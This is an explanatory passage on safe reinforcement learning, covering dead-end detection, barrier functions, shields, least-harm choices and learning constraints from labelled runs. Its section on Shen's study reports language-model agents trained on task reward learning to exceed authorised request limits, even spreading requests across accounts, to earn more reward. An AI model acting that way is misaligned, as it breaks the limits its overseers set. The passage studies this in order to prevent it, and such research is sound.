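The agent doesn't know which states an action can lead to, so it keeps a list of those it has seen after each action. Because the lists start empty, every action looks safe at first. After each episode, the agent adds what it observed, recomputes the sets and plans the best policy that uses only the actions it still considers safe. It subtracts a margin from the average cost it has observed, so it classes a state as unsafe only when the evidence is strong.

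In the vehicle example, this takes more than one collision, even if we ignore the noise and let the agent share its experience across time steps. To recognise d = 5, v = 4 as a dead end, the agent must learn that all three actions lead to dead ends. Braking leads to d = 2, v = 3, keeping the speed leads to d = 1, v = 4, and accelerating leads to d = 0, v = 5. In the last two states, every action hits the wall. At d = 2, v = 3, keeping the speed and accelerating both hit the wall, and braking leads to d = 0, v = 2, where every action hits it. The agent therefore has to collide 11 times before it can identify keeping its speed at d = 9 as the mistake.

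The agent could avoid ten of these collisions if a designer told it that braking is always the safest action in front of a wall. The single episode in the first table would then be enough to show that d = 5, 2 and 0 are all dead ends, because the vehicle braked in each of these states and still crashed.

#### How much violation to expect

Xiong and colleagues measure safety by adding up max(c(s) − τ, 0) over all steps of training. A very safe step therefore can't offset an unsafe one, as it can in methods that limit the expected total cost. For S states, A actions and T steps in total, they proved that with high probability the sum is at most of the order of

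√(S·T) + S²·A·H²

ignoring logarithmic factors. The total grows more slowly than T, so the average violation per step falls towards zero. When the first term dominates, four times as much training halves the average. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least some gap g, S/g replaces the first term, and the total stays nearly constant however long training lasts.

The second term covers violations caused by surprises. When an action leads to a next state that the agent hasn't seen it lead to before, the plan for that episode may fail, with up to H steps of violation. This can happen at most S²·A·H times, which is about 270,000 for the vehicle with distances up to 10, speeds up to 5 and episodes of 20 steps. That is a worst case, and a designer can often improve on it. Each of the vehicle's actions has only one outcome, which reduces the number to about 4,000, and sharing experience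 across time steps would reduce it to about 200.

No algorithm can do much better in general. Xiong and colleagues showed that any method that earns a good reward on all problems of this kind must accumulate a violation of order √(S·T) on some of them. According to their theorem, their method earns less reward than the best safe policy by an amount of order √(H²·S·A·T), though the abstract has H³ instead of H².

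The definition of a potentially unsafe state does not depend on probability. On the icy road, it includes d = 8, v = 4, where the risk is only 0.1%. If slides of any length were possible, however unlikely, every state in which the vehicle had to keep moving would be potentially unsafe. The method requires a starting state that isn't potentially unsafe, so it would not apply to such a road.

### Barrier functions from unsafe regions

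When states and actions are continuous, engineers often describe the safe set by a control barrier function h(x), which is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. At every moment, the action must satisfy

(rate of change of h) ≥ −α(h)

where α(h) is zero at the edge and grows with h. The agent may approach the edge, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

Marzari gives the example of an object that must stay between x = −1 and x = 1 and whose velocity u the agent sets directly. With h = 1 − x² and α(h) = h, the condition for positive x is u ≤ (1 − x²)/(2x). The object may move outwards at up to 0.75 when x is 0.5, at about 0.11 when x is 0.9, and not at all when x is 1.

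A barrier function has to reflect what the machine can do. The distance d wouldn't work for the braking vehicle, because at d = 0, v = 2 every action makes d negative. The expression d − v(v − 1)/2 does work, at least as a check at each step, because whenever it is zero or more, braking keeps it at zero or more.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues used a barrier function in the 2025 controller that stopped the aquatic drone's collisions. The thesis describes how it works:

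1. As in CROP, each collision during training marks a box. For the drone, the box has a width of 0.2, based on the boat's size, its top speed and an assumed strongest current.
2. After training, a probabilistic verifier lists the parts of these boxes in which the finished policy behaves unsafely.
3. While the robot moves, a barrier function compares its squared distance from an obstacle with the square of a safe distance.
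4. If the policy's action breaks the barrier condition, a small optimisation finds the smallest change to the forward and turning speeds that satisfies it.

Marzari tested this on policies from five training algorithms, including SAC (soft actor-critic), another standard method. The table shows the results for the Turtlebot.

| Training method | Collisions in simulation, uncorrected | Collisions on the real robot, uncorrected | Real successes, uncorrected | Real successes, corrected |
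| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 15.0% | 11.0% | 89.0% | 100% |
| fixed penalty | 3.3% | 2.9% | 97.1% | 100% |
| constrained method | 0.5% | 16.9% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| SAC | 8.1% | 25.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| P3O | 0.2% | 8.6% | 91.4% | 100% |

With the correction, no policy collided in simulation or on the real robot. The constrained method looked almost perfectly safe in simulation but hit something in about one in six real runs. The real tests used only ten random start and goal pairs, with the three best policies from each method, so they can't rule out rare collisions.

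The correction also helped robots that had stopped moving. Some of the listed regions contained no obstacle, but the policy got stuck there. For the aquatic drone, the success rate of the constrained policies rose from 84% to 94%.

The thesis doesn't guarantee that the safe set is free of dead ends. It argues that the set is valid because it is what remains after removing the unsafe regions, but a set can exclude every known unsafe region and still contain states that inevitably lead into one. Checking for such states would require the backward computation. The gap probably matters little for the Turtlebot, because its motion model assumes that it can change speed instantly. A boat keeps drifting, so the result for a boat also depends on the low-level controller and on sufficient safety margins.

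The printed formula for the safe distance also seems wrong. It takes the larger of a fixed threshold and the robot's distance from the centre of an unsafe region, so the required distance from obstacles would grow as the robot moved away from that region. The real experiments used a fixed safe distance of 0.15.

The designer supplies the margins and a model of the robot's motion, but the method works with any finished policy. It does not make training safer, because it needs the collisions from training to find the unsafe regions.

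### Do shields scale?

The main objection to shields is that backward computation has to examine every state. A flying robot described by ten numbers, each with only 20 possible values, has about ten trillion states. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) make the same criticism of barrier functions, saying they are hard to construct and verify for machines with many state variables and are often too cautious.

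One way to reduce the number of states is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, every free square can hold a coin, and each coin doubles the number of states. But the coins don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. Without them, just over 100,000 states remained, few enough to compute β for every state. This works only if somebody knows which details are irrelevant, and a robot with 20 distance readings may have few details that can be left out.

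Yun and colleagues check states one at a time instead of computing the set. They start with a small region in which a simple controller is certain to keep the machine safe, such as steady flight well below a ceiling. They then train a backup policy to return the machine to that region. A state counts as safe if, in simulation, the backup policy reaches the region within a fixed time without harm on the way. Each check is quick, and the agent only has to check the states it meets.

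For the braking vehicle, the small region could be all states with v = 0, and the backup policy would be to brake. A poor backup policy would still be safe but too cautious. If the vehicle waited one step before braking, it would need a distance of v(v + 1)/2 to stop, so at speed 4 it would have to keep a distance of 10 instead of 6.

Yun and colleagues train the backup policy by giving it a score of βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps and 0 if it fails. Here β is a discount factor below 1, so faster safe returns score higher. A second policy then learns the actual task. A final layer makes the smallest change to that policy's action that still lets the backup policy bring the machine back.

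The tests used a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling. In both tasks, the requested path left the safe area, so following it perfectly was impossible. Each row covers 10,000 episodes per task.

| Method | Safe episodes, vehicle | Sideways error, vehicle | Safe episodes, quadrotor | Position error, quadrotor |
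| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| constrained SAC | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| SAC with a large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| hand-designed backup policy | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| learned backup policy | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

Of these methods, only the learned backup policy was both completely safe and accurate on the two tasks. The large penalty did surprisingly well and was more accurate than the hand-designed backup policy on the quadrotor, but it has no guarantee.

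The difference between the two backup policies comes from the size of their safe sets. The hand-designed policy could return safely from 60% of the quadrotor states that mattered for the task, and the learned policy could do so from 84%. On the vehicle task, with a longer time limit, the learned policy's safe set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set at the one speed tested.

Without the final layer, the trained quadrotor policy had no safe episodes. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made the tracking errors 41% to 45% larger, so the policy also benefits from learning with the layer in place.

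The computation is manageable. Training the quadrotor took about 13 hours on one graphics card, and each decision takes 0.62 milliseconds. Having two walls as well as the ceiling nearly tripled the number of inequalities in the final layer, from 110 to 312, but increased training time by only 13% and decision time by 32%.

This answers the objection well for machines with known physics. The guarantee requires an exact, deterministic model or a differentiable simulator, so it doesn't help a robot that has to learn from its own collisions how the world responds. All the tests were in simulation.

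### Choosing the least harm

A robot can still reach a state where no action is safe, because its model was wrong, someone stepped in front of it, or it was still learning. At d = 0, v = 2, the vehicle will hit the wall at speed 1 if it brakes, 2 if it keeps its speed, and 3 if it accelerates. Braking is the best choice, although it is the action CROP would have forbidden.

A yes-or-no cost can't express this, because all three collisions have a cost of 1. The designer has to supply a measure of severity, such as the speed at impact. Methods that reason about dead ends don't always use one. Xiong and colleagues' algorithm ignores the cost and maximises the reward in any state it classifies as potentially unsafe, so a vehicle rewarded for speed would accelerate into the wall.

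Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent two objectives. In states from which it can avoid all future violations, the agent maximises the reward and must keep the cost at zero. In all other states, it ignores the reward and minimises the discounted sum of future costs.

An earlier method minimised only the worst single violation. Suppose the agent can either violate the limit once by 3 and be safe afterwards, or violate it by 2 at every step forever. Under the earlier method, the agent would choose the second option because its worst violation is smaller. The discounted sum of violations is 3 for the first option and 2/(1 − γ) for the second, which is 200 for γ = 0.99, so an agent that minimises this sum chooses the first option.

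Ganai and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic world, their agent returns to safety whenever it can, provided γ is close enough to 1. This condition is necessary because, in the example, the endless violation would have the smaller sum if γ were below 1/3.

Discounting can also make the agent postpone harm instead of reducing it. With γ = 0.9, a collision of severity 4 that happens 15 steps later has a discounted cost of 0.82, less than that of a collision of severity 1 now. A designer who wants the mildest collision should therefore use a γ close to 1 for the cost, even if the reward uses a lower value.

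When outcomes are random, few states are completely safe or completely hopeless. To handle this, Ganai and colleagues train a network to estimate the probability that even the safest policy will cause a violation, and use that probability to weight the two objectives. On six simulated tasks, their method gave the best overall balance of reward and cost. On one task, reaching buttons among moving obstacles, the earlier method earned slightly more reward but caused more than three times as many violations. When they put the worst-violation objective into their own method, costs rose sharply. A standard constrained method with a limit of zero caused few violations but earned almost no reward.

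In another task, two drones had to fly through a narrow tunnel without hitting the walls. They had to stay at least 0.5 metres apart, and preferably no more than 0.8 metres apart so that they could communicate. The designers ranked hitting a wall as worse than coming too close to each other. The drones never touched the walls and usually stayed at least 0.5 metres apart, but they went out of communication range while one waited for the other to pass.

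## Learning constraints from labelled behaviour

Almost every method so far depends on a signal or a list that identifies harm. CROP, for example, can't collect a property until the cost signal turns positive. Some tasks have no such signal. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. The swerve is fine at low speed but may be unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so a fixed penalty for leaving the lane would be wrong in one case or the other. A person who watches the drive can still judge whether it was acceptable.

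Such a judgement covers the whole run, so it doesn't show whether one action caused harm immediately, an early mistake made harm unavoidable, or many small faults added up.

### Temporal logic and its score

One way to use these judgements is to turn them into an explicit rule. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about how things develop over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". If a robot at position x has to stay between walls at −1.2 and 1.0, the rule is

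always ( x ≥ −1.2 and x ≤ 1.0 )

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives each run a robustness score. The score is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if the run breaks it, and its size is the margin by which the run does so. For a single comparison, the score is the distance from the limit. "And" takes the lowest score of its parts and "or" the highest. "Always" takes the lowest score over time and "eventually" the highest.

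A run through the positions 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 comes within 0.1 of the right wall, so it scores 0.1. If the robot goes on to 1.1, the score falls to −0.1.

### Filling in a template

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a rule of this kind in which the numbers are blank. Their method fills them in as follows:

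1. An expert supplies ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones.
2. The program looks for the numbers that best separate the two groups. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the error depends on the numbers and tries the values with the largest expected improvement.
3. A constrained training algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier trains a policy under the resulting rule. Each step in a state with a negative score costs 1, and the permitted total is zero.
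4. The trained policy carries out 50 new runs, and the expert labels each one safe or unsafe. A run is safe only if every state in it is.
5. If the share of safe runs is above a chosen threshold, the program stops. Otherwise it adds the new runs to the old ones and returns to step 2.

The error in step 2 is the average of the fraction of safe runs that the rule rejects and the fraction of unsafe runs that it accepts. With 90 safe runs and 10 unsafe ones, a rule that accepts every run gets only 10% of them wrong, but its error by this measure is 50%.

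Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot earned reward for circling fast and wide, but walls on the left and right cut across the circle. In the second, it had to reach a series of goals without entering any of eight circular hazards. The third was HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner with a speed limit. The costs in the table are violations per episode at the end of training, averaged over three training runs.

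| Task | Unknown numbers | Rounds of labelling | Cost, no rule | Cost, learned rule | Cost, true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| two walls | 2 | 9 | 390.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| eight hazards | 16 | 17 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
| speed limit | 1 | 6 | 957.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The learned rule removed almost all violations when it had one or two unknown numbers. When it had 16 unknown numbers (the two coordinates of each hazard's centre), it removed only half of the violations after about 870 labelled runs.

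The learned hazard rule was worse than its 5.3% error on labelled runs suggests. One of the learned centres was 0.6 from the true one, and each hazard had a radius of 0.4, so that learned circle covered only about 14% of the real hazard. The policy trained with this rule could drive through most of the rest without penalty. It also earned more reward than the policy trained with the true rule (16.5 against 11.5), as we would expect if it was taking short cuts through the hazards. Training rewards a policy for finding places where a rule is too lenient, so a small error in classifying runs can lead to many violations.

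### What the template already contains

The hazard template specifies eight circular hazards with a radius of 0.4 and uses only the robot's position. Of the six kinds of task-level knowledge, the designer has therefore supplied which inputs matter and most of the shape of the dangerous region. The labels define what counts as harm, and the program learns where the region is.

The learned coordinates are also specific to one room. The hazard rule would need new labels whenever somebody moved the hazards, while a hand-written rule about the distance to the nearest obstacle would work in any room.

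In these experiments, a program rather than a person labelled the new runs by comparing each one with the true rule, so the labels contained no mistakes. The true rule also had the same form as the template, so the right answer was among the candidates. If a designer had overlooked a ninth hazard, no choice of the 16 numbers could have described the room correctly, and unsafe runs through that hazard might have shifted the other circles away from their correct positions. Yifru and Baheri list the template, the starting runs and the labelling work as limitations, and they don't guarantee a safe policy.

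*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) needs no template because it searches over the form of the rule as well as its numbers. It keeps a population of formulas and changes them at random or swaps parts between them. It favours formulas that every expert demonstration satisfies and that the policies trained so far often break. It then trains a new policy under the best formula and repeats the search. On four simulated tasks, this method led to fewer violations than other ways of learning constraints from demonstrations.

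The method learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of labelled runs, which makes it easier to learn a wrong rule. If the expert always happened to pass a table on the left, a formula that forbids passing on the right would fit the demonstrations perfectly. Cho and colleagues prefer short formulas, which limits such accidental rules but can't exclude them.

### A rule that names no action

A safety property forbids a particular action in a region, while the rules in this section describe states or whole runs. For a robot in a corner, "never touch a wall" covers both going forward and turning left. If harm is immediate, the rule determines the unsafe set U(s), which contains every action that leads to a forbidden state. Each unsafe action doesn't need its own rule, and the left turn counts as unsafe even if the robot has never tried it.

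The policy still has to learn which actions comply with the rule, and without a model of how the world responds, it learns this by breaking the rule. Verification is also harder without such a model, because checking "never touch a wall" requires a description of where each action leads. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that treats safety only at the level of whole runs lacks the flexibility to choose individual safe actions.

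In a dead end, where every action breaks the rule, the robustness score could rank the actions by severity, but Yifru and Baheri's cost depends only on whether the score is negative.

A rule about a whole run can also make the same action right at one time and wrong at another. If a delivery robot must wait until a light has turned green, it needs to know whether the light has already changed, which its current sensor readings may not show. Cho and colleagues solve this by adding the state of an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far the run has satisfied the rule, to the policy's input, so that the policy can distinguish the two situations.

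### Finding the steps that led to a rejection

TraCeS, a system by Low and colleagues, does not use an explicit rule. It learns how much each step contributed to the rejection of a run, without being given the true cost or how much of it is acceptable. It assumes that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

A neural network gives every step a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors gives the estimated probability that the run is still acceptable:

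P(acceptable) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

A factor near 1 means that the step did little damage, and a low factor means that it made a violation much more likely. The cost of step t is −log pₜ. Here is an invented run of four steps:

| Step | Factor | Probability that the run is still acceptable | Cost of the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 1.20 |
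| 4 | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Training adjusts the network so that the product is close to 1 for accepted runs and close to 0 for rejected ones. A single rejection doesn't identify the bad step, but comparing many runs can. If step 2 resembles steps that also occur in accepted runs, giving it a low factor would make the predictions for those runs too low. The network fits the labels better by giving the low factor to a kind of step that occurs mainly in rejected runs.

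The costs then go into ordinary constrained training. The designer chooses the share of runs that should be acceptable, 90% in the main experiments, and the policy has to keep its average total cost below −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than the 90% target. Suppose 95% of a policy's runs have an estimated probability of 1 of being acceptable, and the other 5% have a probability of 0.01. The average probability is about 95%, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.23, which is above the limit, so the policy still has to improve.

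Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25 on the total cost. Its average cost was below 25 on all 12. A simpler network that also had to learn the cost and the limit failed on seven. Even PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and access to the true cost went over the limit on five, though it usually earned more reward.

TraCeS used about 2,600 to 8,800 labelled runs per task, plus stored data to pretrain the network. With only 1,000 labelled runs, it still met the limit on every task, but its reward fell by a quarter on Walker2d, a simulated walker with a speed limit.

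A program produced these labels from the true cost, and they were more detailed than one judgement per run. In the longer tasks, it checked every 20 steps whether the run was still acceptable, so a run of 1,000 steps received 50 labels. Since violations are permanent, the labels show to within 20 steps when a run became unacceptable. With a single label at the end of each run and 5,000 labelled runs, TraCeS exceeded the cost limit on two of four tasks. On HalfCheetah, the average cost was 50.8.

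Wrong labels also worsened results on some tasks. With 1,000 labelled runs and 5% of the labels reversed, the average cost on Hopper, the one-legged runner, rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while costs on the other three tasks tested stayed within the limit.

In a small test, a human annotator labelled 100 episodes for each of three training runs according to whether HalfCheetah fell over. Afterwards, HalfCheetah stayed upright in 67% of test episodes, compared with 50% for an earlier method and 33% for the simpler network. These figures are encouraging but imprecise, since each method had only 30 test episodes.

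The learned costs tended to peak close to the moment when the true total passed 25. This shows that the network can locate a violation, but the step that takes the total over the limit is no worse than the earlier steps that added to the total. Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as useful for training, not as a recovery of the true costs. An engineer who forbade the action at the peak could repeat the mistake of blaming the last action before a collision.

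### Limits that depend on permission

A software agent's action is often harmless in itself but forbidden because nobody has authorised it. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built tasks for language models in which a program can check exactly whether an action is authorised.

In one task, the agent must complete computing jobs locally or by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send. The service accepts more than that, and the extra requests produce real additional work, so breaking the limit increases the reward. Every such task has two verified properties: the agent can reach the goal within the limit, and at least one run that breaks the limit earns more than any run that respects it.

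The check covers the whole history. It adds up all the requests, even if the agent spreads them over several accounts, and a violation still counts if the agent later corrects it. Like the rules for robots above, the check has no list of forbidden actions. It allows a request while some of the allowance remains and forbids the same request once the allowance is used up.

Shen compared ordinary training on the task reward with training on

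task reward − λ·I

where I is 1 if the run contains any violation and 0 otherwise. For the best compliant run to score higher than the best violating one, λ has to exceed the difference between their task rewards. If these were 0.70 and 0.95, for example, λ would have to be more than 0.25. A designer who knows the range of possible rewards can therefore choose a large enough value in advance. Shen used λ = 1.

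The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model. The table gives results for the request task, with 48 attempts for each model and allowance. Work is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attempts that broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| goal reached without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| work done, tight allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
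| work done, generous allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Ordinary training made the agent more productive but much less compliant, so an evaluation that measured only its work would have shown a clear success. The agent trained with the penalty did little extra work under the tight allowance but made good use of the generous one, so it had not simply learned to send fewer requests.

Violations spread even when few training tasks rewarded them. In a run where only a quarter of the tasks did so, the agent had learned by 128 training updates to commit a violation in 97.9% of its attempts at the request task.

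The penalty also helped with limits the agent had not met in training. When each account had its own allowance, the agent trained with the penalty broke the limit in 15 of 96 attempts, compared with 78 for ordinary training and 33 for the original model. In another test, the owner changed the rules for approving a product while the agent was working on it. The agent completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation after training with the penalty, compared with 53.1% after ordinary training and 67% before training. When the tasks combined changing rules with changing permissions, the agent trained with the penalty completed only 36 of 64 attempts without a violation, compared with 29 for ordinary training.

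In these experiments, the designer supplied nearly all the knowledge about safety. People wrote the main task mechanisms and the checks, and the agent's instructions stated the limits. The agent learned how to work within them. Part of the design work can be automated. When Shen asked a language model to write new workflows, 7 of 24 requests produced a workflow that passed all the checks. But those checks can only enforce limits that a person or a model has included.

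### Behaviour that nobody has labelled

The main objection to learning from labels is that they cover only what the policy has already done. For example, Yifru and Baheri's program learned a speed limit of 3.35 when the true one was 3.21, yet the learned rule classified every labelled run correctly. This is possible only if no labelled run had a top speed between the two limits.

Repeated labelling corrects some errors of this kind much better than others. In the task with two walls, the true limits were −1.20 and 1.0, and the program learned −0.93 and 1.06. The learned limit on the right is too lenient, so a policy that uses the extra space produces unsafe runs. Labelling those runs moves the limit back, so the error is corrected only after violations occur.

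On the left, the rule is too strict. As with an overcautious safety critic, this error tends to last, because a policy trained to stay above −0.93 will rarely enter the harmless space beyond it. The stopping test doesn't detect the error because it measures only the share of safe runs, so a robot that hardly moved would pass.

Choosing which runs to label can help. TraCeS selects the runs whose total cost is most uncertain, and it retrains its network as the policy changes. With 1,000 labelled runs, this kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while labelling randomly chosen runs failed on two. However, TraCeS can choose only from runs the policy has produced.

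Even complete and correct labels may come too late to fix an agent that has already learned to break limits. Shen continued training such an agent, either with the task reward alone or with the penalty added. The agent broke the limit in 44 of 48 attempts at the request task with the reward alone, and in 34 of 48 with the penalty. The checks caught every violation, so missing labels can't explain the result. Training with the penalty from the start worked far better.

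Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use examples that don't have to come from the policy's own behaviour. Their program lists every candidate rule that fits the labels so far, constructs a run that one rule allows and another forbids, and asks a teacher to judge it. For example, one rule might require a delivery after every pickup, while another also forbids picking up a second object before the delivery. The program would then ask about the sequence "pickup, pickup, delivery". For HalfCheetah, it could ask about a run with a top speed of 3.3. Nobody has to carry out the run, so an unsafe example need not cause any harm.

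The program identified all 36 rules in the tests when it compared every remaining candidate. On average it needed 6.2 labels beyond the initial ten, or 2.5 when it considered only sequences possible in the environment. The teacher was simulated and made no mistakes. Roy and Huang guarantee success only if the true rule is among the candidates. Their rules refer to named events such as "pickup", so somebody must define the relevant events before the program can ask about them.
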